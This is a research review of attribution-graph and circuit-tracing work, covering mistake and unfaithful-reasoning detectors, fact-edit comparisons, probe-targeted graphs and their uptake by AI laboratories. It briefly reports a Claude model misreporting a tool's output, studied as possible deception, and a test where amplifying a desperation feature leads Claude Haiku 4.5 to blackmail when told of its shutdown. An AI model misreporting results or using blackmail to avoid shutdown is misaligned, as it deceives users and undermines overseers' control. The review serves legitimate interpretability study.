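Zhao and colleagues at Meta introduced CRV, a method for detecting mistakes in a model's reasoning. It builds a graph for each step of the model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before its answer. A classifier then uses the graph's structure to predict whether the step is correct. If correct and incorrect reasoning produce graphs with different structures, a program could detect mistakes without anyone interpreting the features.

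*CodeCircuit* applies the same idea to code, using Gemma Scope transcoders. Gemma 2 2B wrote short programs, GPT-4o marked each line as correct or incorrect, and the researchers drew a graph for every line. They reduced each graph to a list of statistics, such as the number of active features, the density of connections and the share of influence from error nodes. A classifier learned to recognise incorrect lines from these statistics.

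The table below shows AUROC, the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen incorrect line a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing gives 50%.

| Language | Trained on the same language | Best result when trained on another language | Best simpler baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 79.9% | 55.4% | 51.4% |
| Java | 68.1% | 62.2% | 57.5% |
| C++ | 72.2% | 59.3% | 59.1% |

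The graphs clearly contain some information about errors. But the baselines, which use the model's confidence or the path of its activations through the layers, are easy to beat because they hardly do better than chance. A classifier trained on the same labels and the model's ordinary activations, without transcoders, would be a more informative comparison. So would one that uses only the length and position of each line, because longer prompts have more active features and the graph classifier may partly be measuring length.

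Most of the classifier's advantage disappears on a new language, though the researchers describe the results across languages as robust. It also raises many false alarms, flagging 78% of the correct Python lines when set to catch 95% of the incorrect ones.

*CodeCircuit* also reports fixing a bug in code written by Gemma. The model's binary search contained the faulty line "high = mid", which can make the program loop forever. Suppressing one feature changed the line to "high = mid - 1". A single repaired bug doesn't show that the method could fix bugs in general.

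A chain of thought can also be unfaithful, meaning that it does not describe how the model reached its answer. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) introduced CIE-Scorer, a detector for this problem built with the transcoders that the CRV team had released for Llama 3.1 8B.

CIE-Scorer traces only a few tokens in each sentence to save computation. It finds tokens where the model was uncertain, replaces each one, and measures how much the rest of the sentence and the model's next predictions change. It then builds a small graph around the most important tokens. A neural network converts these graphs into one description of the whole chain of thought, and a second description comes from the model's ordinary activations on the same sentences. The larger the mismatch between the two descriptions, the more likely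 CIE-Scorer is to classify the reasoning as unfaithful.

Shen and colleagues tested CIE-Scorer on four sets of questions and measured F1, which combines the share of unfaithful answers a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. CIE-Scorer beat the best alternative by 1.4 to 4.2 points, and CRV was never the best alternative. On logic and mathematics questions and on questions about common misconceptions, the strongest competitor was a language model that read the reasoning and graded it against a rubric.

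CRV ran out of memory on two of the four sets, even with an 80 GB GPU. On the other two it scored 66.7 and 62.8, against 67.3 and 70.3 for the language model judge. The test is slightly unfair to CRV, which was designed to detect incorrect reasoning, because unfaithful reasoning can still be correct.

CIE-Scorer's small lead is uncertain because it learned from labelled examples, while the judge worked from a rubric. The paper again doesn't compare it with a simple classifier trained on the model's activations. Two of the paper's tables also disagree, with the mathematics scores in one appearing as the biology scores in the other. If the second table is correct, CIE-Scorer's F1 for biology is 72.2, below the best alternative's 76.2.

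The labels are a more basic problem. People decided which answers were unfaithful by applying fixed criteria to the questions and the reasoning, but they could not observe how the model had reached its answer. Shen and colleagues therefore show only that information from inside the model helps predict these judgements. To show that it detects real unfaithfulness, researchers would need cases where they know the true cause of the answer, for example because they planted it.

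### Editing a fact and comparing the graphs

A graph for a prompt about the Eiffel Tower contains many features, and it isn't obvious which of them represent the fact that the tower is in Paris. *Circuit-Diff* identifies candidate features by changing the fact and comparing graphs. Edward Friedman and Xiangchen Song, of Carnegie Mellon University, edited the weights of Gemma 2 2B so that the model placed the tower in Rome. They used the same CLT to draw graphs from before and after the edit, then looked for features that had appeared or disappeared. They built the software on circuit-tracer and released it as a separate package.

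In this example, the edited model lost features that respond to the Louvre and the French Revolution, and gained features for Julius Caesar, Romulus and Remus, and the papacy. The edit therefore brought in ideas associated with Rome as well as the word "Rome".

However, a simple comparison finds far too many differences. Across 500 edits, features that were not in the old graph typically made up 94% of the new one. The researchers therefore measured how much activations change on prompts about other subjects, which the edit should not affect, and kept only features whose activations changed by more than this amount. This reduced the share to 14%.

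They then tested the selected features in the unedited model. On 24 facts, they amplified the top 5% of the features that had appeared and measured the change in the logit of the new answer. It rose by about 10.0, compared with 5.9 for the same number of features chosen by their influence in the graph. For features that had disappeared, the method had no clear advantage. Suppressing them lowered the old answer's logit by 42.4, compared with 41.3 for features chosen by influence alone. With the filter for unrelated changes, features chosen by influence alone did better, lowering the logit by 35.3 compared with 24.8 for the method.

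*Circuit-Diff* is therefore useful for finding features linked to an answer the model does not yet give. Ranking features by influence is simpler and works about as well for finding the features behind the model's current answer.

Some features appeared after a dozen unrelated edits, and a few of them were in the layers that the editing method changes. These features probably reflect the method rather than any particular fact, and the researchers suggest discounting features that recur like this.

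### Tracing a concept the model does not mention

An attribution graph normally starts from a possible next token, so it can leave out things the model detects but doesn't output. If a report quotes an insult and continues with "The platform", the model may predict "removed", and a graph for that word may not show how the model detected the insult.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, solve this by starting the graph from a linear probe, a simple classifier that looks for a concept in a model's activations. The probe's score is

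S = θ · x

where x is the residual stream and θ is the direction that the probe has learned for the concept. A logit is also a dot product with the residual stream, so the rest of the method can stay the same. The researchers call this concept-targeted attribution. They tested it with CLTs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B.

For each prompt they drew one graph for the probe and another for the next token. They then removed features that appeared in only one of the graphs, or in both, and measured the effects. These are the results for two concepts in Gemma:

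| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next token changed | Truthfulness score | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Only in the probe's graph | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Only in the token's graph | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| In both graphs | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

Removing the features found only in the toxicity probe's graph reduced the probe's score by more than half and never changed the next token. Gemma can evidently recognise toxic text using features that have little to do with what it writes next.

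Palit and colleagues call this a clean double dissociation, which is too strong for truthfulness. The features found only in the truthfulness probe's graph had a modest effect on the score and changed a quarter of the next tokens, while the shared features accounted for most of the score. In Llama, removing the features found only in the probe's graph had almost no effect. Some separation is also expected because the researchers selected features that influence one target and do not appear in the other's graph.

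They also tested whether the shape of a graph predicts the probe's accuracy. They calculated 35 statistics for every layer and each of four concepts, and trained a model to predict the probe's accuracy from them. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the real accuracies, compared with 0.08 for predictions based only on the layer. Accurate probes tended to have graphs in which a few strong features supplied most of the influence.

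The correlation may be somewhat inflated. The researchers never split a combination of concept and layer between the training and test data, but they could still train on the toxicity probe at layer 13 and test on the one at layer 14, and neighbouring layers are often similar. Holding out a whole concept would be a stricter test. Anyone with labelled data can measure a probe's accuracy directly, without a graph, so the practical value of Palit and colleagues' method is that it shows which features a probe depends on. This could reveal that a toxicity probe is responding to something other than toxicity.

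### Which models, which groups and whose code

The outside studies have a few things in common:

| Work | Models | Built on | Main institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire | GPT-2 small | Anthropic's method, own code | Goodfire |
| *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* | Gemma 3 4B | circuit-tracer, extended | University of Illinois |
| Mazur and colleagues | FLUX.1, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Anthropic's method, own code | HSE University |
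| Birardi and Paulo | Gemma 2 2B | Neuronpedia's graphs | Orma Lab, EleutherAI |
| Arora and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 32B | Their own neuron tracing | Stanford, Transluce |
| *CodeCircuit* | Gemma 2 2B | CRV and Gemma Scope | Universities of Illinois and Edinburgh |
| Shen and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | CRV's transcoders | Jilin University |
| *Circuit-Diff* | Gemma 2 2B | circuit-tracer | Carnegie Mellon |
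| Palit and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B | Anthropic's method with a new target | University of Toronto, Max Planck Institute |

The language models in these nine studies are small. Gemma 2 2B appears in four of the studies, probably because it has had public transcoders the longest and Neuronpedia can draw its graphs. The largest, Qwen3 32B, is in the study that traces neurons and so needs no transcoders. Findings about a two-billion-parameter model may not hold for the much larger models that people now use.

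Most of the authors work at universities, and several studies have only two or three authors. Carnegie Mellon's undergraduate research centre funded Friedman's work on *Circuit-Diff*. Paulo also contributed to the joint survey of August 2025, and Draye and Palit also worked on CLT-Forge.

Little of these groups' code seems to have been added to circuit-tracer. The clearest example is support for Top-K transcoders, which Zheng Zhao, a co-author of *CodeCircuit*, added with Hanna in April 2026. The other groups, including the two that built directly on the library, generally published their code in their own repositories. A user who wants to trace an image or compare two graphs therefore has to install a separate program, which may not be updated for new versions of circuit-tracer.

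Groups have reused each other's ideas and trained transcoders more easily. *Circuit-Diff* uses Birardi and Paulo's rules to assign roles to features, and Palit and colleagues borrowed CRV's idea of predicting accuracy from a graph's shape. Shen and colleagues could start from CRV's transcoders for an eight-billion-parameter model instead of training a new set.

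## Whether outside work returned to the frontier laboratories

Outside groups kept most of their code in their own repositories, but a laboratory can learn from a result without using the code behind it. When Anthropic released circuit-tracer in May 2025, it hoped that others would use the tools to study new behaviours and write "extensions that improve the tools themselves". Because the laboratories publish only part of their research, it is hard to check whether they used any such improvements.

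### What would count as a return

A laboratory can respond to outside work in four ways, from a citation to use in a system card, the report it publishes on a new model's abilities and safety tests:

| What the laboratory does | Evidence needed | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Cites the work | A reference in a paper | The citation may be a courtesy, or may credit the wrong group |
| Writes a paper with the outsiders | The author list, with each person's employer at the time | Some "outsiders" may be Fellows or former staff |
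| Changes its own method | A stated reason, or a change that closely matches the outside result | Both groups may have had the idea independently |
| Uses the result on a production model or in a safety assessment | A system card or similar document that credits the outside work | The laboratory may be using a method it invented itself |

This section counts someone as an outsider if they neither worked for the laboratory nor had a place in one of its programmes at the time. Fellows are the hardest to classify. They usually come from universities and often return to them, but the laboratory supports their projects and its staff supervise the work. Counting those projects as outside work would make a laboratory's own programme look like outside influence. By this definition, Dunefsky and Chlenski were outside Anthropic in 2024, but Hanna was not when he wrote circuit-tracer.

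Their MATS project is also the best candidate for outside work that changed Anthropic's method, although it came before the release. Ameisen and colleagues called its core logic essentially the same as their own, which is an unusually strong citation but doesn't show where Anthropic got the idea. Anthropic had already described transcoders in a January 2024 note. The MATS results may well have made Anthropic more confident in the approach, but this is a guess.

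### The joint survey of August 2025

The joint survey by Lindsey and colleagues clearly counts as co-authorship, since its 18 authors include Lindsey, Ameisen and Batson of Anthropic as well as researchers from four other organisations. Lin says Anthropic had spent significant time helping other groups understand the method and implement it properly. Four teams then divided the work of building and testing eleven transcoder designs, which Lin thinks would have been slower and more burdensome for one team.

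Anthropic therefore got results from a wide range of experiments without having to run them all itself. Some ruled out plausible ideas, such as fine-tuning transcoders on the model's predictions. The section on these designs lists five authors, including Piotrowski, who had been an Anthropic Fellow, but none of Anthropic's three senior contributors.

To show that these tests changed Anthropic's methods, we would need evidence that it trained its later models differently because of them. The survey can't provide this evidence, and Anthropic's circuits updates of May and June 2026 do not discuss the tests. Anthropic would also have had to repeat the experiments on a much larger model before relying on them, because they used GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B.

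The survey also includes an outside criticism, that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure. Ameisen and co-authors concede this in their part of the survey, citing Kantamneni and Tegmark's work on addition. Two months later, the Transformer Circuits Thread published an Anthropic study of the geometry behind a counting task. The timing fits a response to the criticism, but Anthropic's researchers could easily have become interested in geometry on their own.

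In the other direction, Nanda and Lindsey ended the survey with a long list of open questions. One was whether a graph could start from a linear probe, which Palit and colleagues later showed. Another was whether a program could group the features, which Birardi and Paulo later did. Paulo had also co-written the survey, so the follow-up work came partly from the same group.

### Whether open models plan ahead

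*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, by Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen, is a more specific test of an Anthropic finding. Anthropic's graphs suggested that Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the rhyme "rabbit" before it began the line. Hanna and Ameisen used circuit-tracer to look for similar planning in five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

Earlier studies had often treated a model as planning if a researcher could predict its later words from its activations. Hanna and Ameisen argue that this is too easy. A model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 is predictable without planning anything. They require an internal representation of a future word or concept that meets two conditions:

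- Forward planning: the representation causes the model to write that word or concept later, beyond the next token.
- Backward planning: the representation also causes the model to write a context that leads up to it.

For example, a model may represent "Austin" while reading "The capital of Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two words later. This meets only the forward condition, because the model could predict the word in between, "is", without knowing the capital.

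A better test is the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". The model has to write "an" before the noun, so it needs some information about the noun in advance. The 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right, while the two smallest models always wrote "a". In a similar task, the model has to choose "is" or "are" before stating the result of a subtraction. Models below 14 billion parameters could often do the subtraction but still wrote phrases such as "there are 1 dog".

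The graphs contained features for "accountant" that were active before the article. When Hanna and Ameisen set features like these to zero, the models did worse on "an" cases. When a model had failed, multiplying the features by five greatly improved its answers, while multiplying random features did not help. Neither zeroing nor multiplying the features had much effect on "a", which is the more common article and so the models' default.

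A simpler explanation is that the "accountant" features happen to raise the logit of "an" directly. To test this, the researchers changed the features again while holding all other features fixed. The effect became much weaker, so much of it must pass through other features, such as those that promote "a" or "an". This is good evidence of planning, though only one word ahead.

The results for poetry were different. Hanna and Ameisen collected 985 opening lines and had each model write a second line. The largest model rhymed about 60% of the time, but its graphs suggested that it usually began the line without having selected a particular ending. Near the end of the line, it attended to the first line and retrieved the sound it had to match.

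The researchers then suppressed the features for that sound and amplified those for a different one. The larger models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, which meets the forward condition. To test the backward condition, they removed the last word from both the original line and the altered one, and had the model complete each while still steering it towards the new rhyme. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often with both, so the altered line did not set up the new rhyme any better than the original.

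The test may have missed some planning, because the rule for selecting rhyme features found only some of them. A few graphs also contained features for a specific word, such as "night" before the phrase "in the night". Still, the results suggest that Anthropic's finding about Haiku does not hold for these smaller models.

This work is useful to Anthropic, but it is weak evidence of outside influence because Hanna did it in the Anthropic Fellows Program and Ameisen is on Anthropic's staff. Hanna also had an OpenAI grant and a Google fellowship. The clearest outside contribution is a citation of Arora and colleagues' neuron tracing.

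### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind is a better example of a laboratory adopting an outside design. McDougall and colleagues explain the choice of models in Gemma Scope 2 by citing Anthropic's CLTs and the transcoders of Dunefsky and colleagues. They wanted to let researchers study computations that run through several layers, including those behind jailbreaks and unfaithful reasoning. Google DeepMind gave much the same reason when it announced the release in December 2025.

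The strongest evidence that outside work returned to a frontier laboratory is that Google DeepMind trained skip transcoders, a design from the non-profit EleutherAI, for the whole Gemma 3 family. This counts as a change of method because the laboratory put substantial computing into the design. However, McDougall and colleagues mistakenly credit the approach to Dunefsky and colleagues.

Shared staff make the broader influence harder to judge. Nanda supervised the MATS project and is an author of the Gemma Scope 2 paper. McDougall, that paper's first author, is also an author of Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing*. Google DeepMind employed Nanda, so it had little need to discover transcoders in the literature.

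The release also gives little information about how Google DeepMind itself uses transcoders. The interpretability team had by then made fundamental research on SAEs and similar tools a lower priority, but hoped other researchers would still find the collection useful. Training transcoders for the open Gemma models is not evidence that the laboratory used transcoders to assess Gemini, its commercial model.

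Researchers at Meta used the method in their own study. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2025) used Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to test CRV, the mistake detector that outside groups later adapted.

They also made a comparison that some of the later studies lack, with probes trained on the model's ordinary activations. These are the AUROC scores:

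| Task | CRV | Best alternative | Best probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | 75.9% | 58.8% | 53.6% |
| Arithmetic | 92.5% | 76.5% | 54.4% |
| School mathematics problems | 70.2% | 62.6% | 56.0% |

The graphs clearly contain information that these probes missed. But the probes used activations averaged over a whole step, which could hide a signal at a single token. Probing only the last token did slightly worse. A probe that could select the relevant token might reduce CRV's lead.

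Both the MATS project and Anthropic's method were outside work for Meta. Zhao and colleagues changed the method for a new purpose and ran it on one of Meta's own models. However, this was a research project, and they describe CRV as needing too much computation to be a practical verifier. Zhao did the work as an intern from the University of Edinburgh, so this is another case where laboratory and university research are hard to separate.

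The credit is again imprecise. The main text attributes the graph-building search to Dunefsky and colleagues, but according to a footnote, the code came from circuit-tracer, which follows Anthropic's later procedure.

### Attribution graphs in Anthropic's safety work

Anthropic tried attribution graphs, among other interpretability methods, in its alignment assessment of a production model, Claude Opus 4.6 (*System Card*, 2026).

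In one test, a tool returned 492 for a mathematics problem whose correct answer was 491. Claude told the user that the tool had returned 491. Features related to bugs and deception were active, so the researchers investigated whether Claude was trying to deceive the user.

Anthropic drew a graph and found two competing paths. One carried an "ends in 92" feature from the tool's result. The other carried an "ends in 91" feature from the user's question, where Claude had already worked out the answer before calling the tool. The path from the question had more influence on the output. Anthropic concluded that the false report came from attention to this earlier calculation, not from an intention to deceive.

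The graph helped to explain where 491 came from, and other methods suggested how Claude represented its answer afterwards. Features for deception became active just after Claude wrote the number. The researchers also used an activation oracle, a model trained to describe activations in words, and its descriptions referred to a deceptive response. When they had Claude continue the conversation as the user, it wrote questions such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?". Anthropic therefore thinks that Claude recognised the discrepancy after writing the number.

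The researchers report no intervention on either path in this case, so by the standard of the Haiku experiments, their explanation is still a plausible hypothesis. The graph was one of several tools in the assessment. The researchers used SAE features and activation oracles to study other puzzles, such as why early versions of the model suddenly answered in Russian.

Anthropic used circuit tracing in a safety assessment, but this is no evidence that it used an outside improvement. It cites only its own earlier work for the graphs. It also built them from weakly causal crosscoders, whose features write only to their own and later layers, instead of transcoders, the component most closely associated with the MATS project.

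There is one indirect link to outside research. For the crosscoder method, the system card cites the July 2025 study of attention by Kamath and colleagues. That study's closest predecessor was apparently the Fudan group's 2024 paper. This chain of citations connects a university to a production model, but it does not show that Anthropic learned the method from Fudan.

Claude Mythos Preview is a less certain case. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods Anthropic used on that model, describes SAE features that researchers ranked by gradient attribution. This ranking estimates how much each feature affects an output but doesn't show how the features are connected. The summary leaves it unclear whether Anthropic also made attribution graphs.

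### Anthropic's circuits updates in 2026

Anthropic was also still using CLTs in its May 2026 update, to study features that look alike but have different effects. Two features with almost the same description were active on the word "green" when Claude answered a question about the colour of grass. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

They differed in the later features they connected to. The ineffective feature led to features for colour codes in software. When the question asked for the code for green instead, suppressing this feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

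The researchers then made ten groups of three to five similar features. In each group, only one feature would change the answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features by how likely they were to have that effect. A score of 0 means that the right feature always came first, and random ranking would give 0.5 on average. In this small test, the score improved modestly, from 0.446 with the usual descriptions to 0.355 when Claude was also shown the later features.

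They also applied the idea to a safety problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally refuses to commit blackmail in a test where it learns that it will be shut down. Of several features related to desperation, only one had connections suggesting that the model would act on desperation instead of discussing it. That feature was also the only one that led the model to blackmail when amplified.

This research depends on TWERA, a co-activation weighting. Dunefsky and colleagues had computed an earlier version of it, but the May update does not credit them or any other outside group for TWERA.

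In June, an Anthropic update still listed attribution graphs among the uses of important features. The update mainly described a project by Kevin Der, a Fellow, and Anthropic staff. Ordinary SAEs produce a separate list of features for each token, so a turn of 500 tokens with 100 active features per token gives 50,000 activations to inspect. Der and colleagues averaged the activations over the whole turn and trained an SAE on the result, which would reduce the list to about 100. They tested this on an open Qwen model. The project is an example of how Fellows' work enters Anthropic's research, but it does not change how attribution graphs work.

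Outside groups had by then proposed improvements in training, faithfulness and attention, but neither update credits any of them. This is weak evidence that the proposals went unused, because a laboratory can change its training code without publishing a note about it. A laboratory that made a similar change could also have thought of it independently. For example, Lange and colleagues published their criticism of CLTs in February 2026, but Olah had already shown in August 2025 that transcoders can learn the wrong mechanism. If Anthropic did change its CLTs to make them more faithful, either study could have prompted the change.

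### Whether newer methods have replaced the graphs

The Transformer Circuits Thread published 13 more items between Olah's note and 6 July 2026. Judging by their titles and short summaries, none introduces a new way of building attribution graphs. Most are about other subjects, such as introspection, emotion concepts and activation oracles.

When Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders in May 2026, it acknowledged that SAEs and attribution graphs produce "complex objects that trained researchers need to carefully interpret". A natural language autoencoder turns an activation into text that anyone can read. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given the couplet about the carrot, this text indicated that the model was planning to end the next line with "rabbit".

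A natural language autoencoder's description is much easier to read than a graph for someone who only wants to know whether a model's activations represent a particular rhyme. But a description of one activation doesn't show which earlier features produced that activation or how it affects the answer. The joint survey by Lindsey and colleagues separates the study of representations from the study of the computations built on them. Natural language autoencoders help mainly with representations, so they can replace attribution graphs for some uses but not all.

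Work on natural language autoencoders competes with circuit tracing for some of the same researchers' time. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) has 20 authors, five of whom had also worked on *Circuit Tracing*, including Ameisen, Lindsey and Batson.

The same author list shows that outside knowledge can also reach a laboratory through hiring. Subhash Kantamneni had argued that models add numbers with a helix, and Samuel Marks had published an early version of the transcoder and put error nodes in circuits. Both now work at Anthropic, though this is not evidence that their earlier results changed its tracing method.

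Neuronpedia has followed the change of emphasis, listing the Jacobian lens and natural language autoencoders ahead of Circuit Tracer on its home page. The Jacobian lens is another Anthropic method that became a public tool people elsewhere could extend. It accompanies a study by Gurnee and colleagues of the small set of representations that Claude can report on and reason with. In October 2026, Neuronpedia announced an improved version and a collaboration with the MIT Media Lab.

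### What limits the return

The release arguably worked well for Anthropic. Anthropic gained collaborators who reproduced many of its findings on other models, compared transcoder designs and reported where the graphs failed. Researchers also learned the method, which makes it easier for laboratories to find people who understand it.

The other reading is that influence ran mostly outward. Anthropic supplied the method, and outsiders applied it to small models without changing how Anthropic studies Claude. The published evidence on the method itself fits this reading better. Anthropic's most easily documented gains are people, tests and public tools.

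Lack of access is part of the reason. Outsiders cannot run the method on Claude, and the models they can trace lack many of the behaviours that matter to a laboratory. Hanna and Ameisen wanted to study more complex planning, such as written reasoning that works backwards from a desired answer, but could not because Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters perform poorly on such tasks.

Compute is the other part, although drawing graphs takes fairly little. The planning experiments can run on a GPU with 40 GB of memory, and take about a day on one H200, a newer data-centre GPU with 140 GB. They also need about 3 TB of disk space. Training the transcoders is harder. Hanna and Ameisen write that open circuit research is still rare on models above 8 billion parameters, and they attribute the even smaller number of large-scale feature studies to the lack of open transcoders.

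CLTs make this worse because the number of parameters they need grows quickly with depth. Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, so a CLT feature needs 13.5 decoder vectors on average. Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers, which raises the average to 31.5, and each vector is almost five times as long. One feature therefore needs about 11 times as many decoder parameters, and a larger model probably needs more features too. Even Google DeepMind trained CLTs only for models of up to 1 billion parameters.

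These barriers also make it hard for a laboratory to judge an outside fix. For example, Lange and colleagues' test for skipped steps requires cutting the link between two layers of the original model, which only Anthropic can do to Claude 3.5 Haiku.
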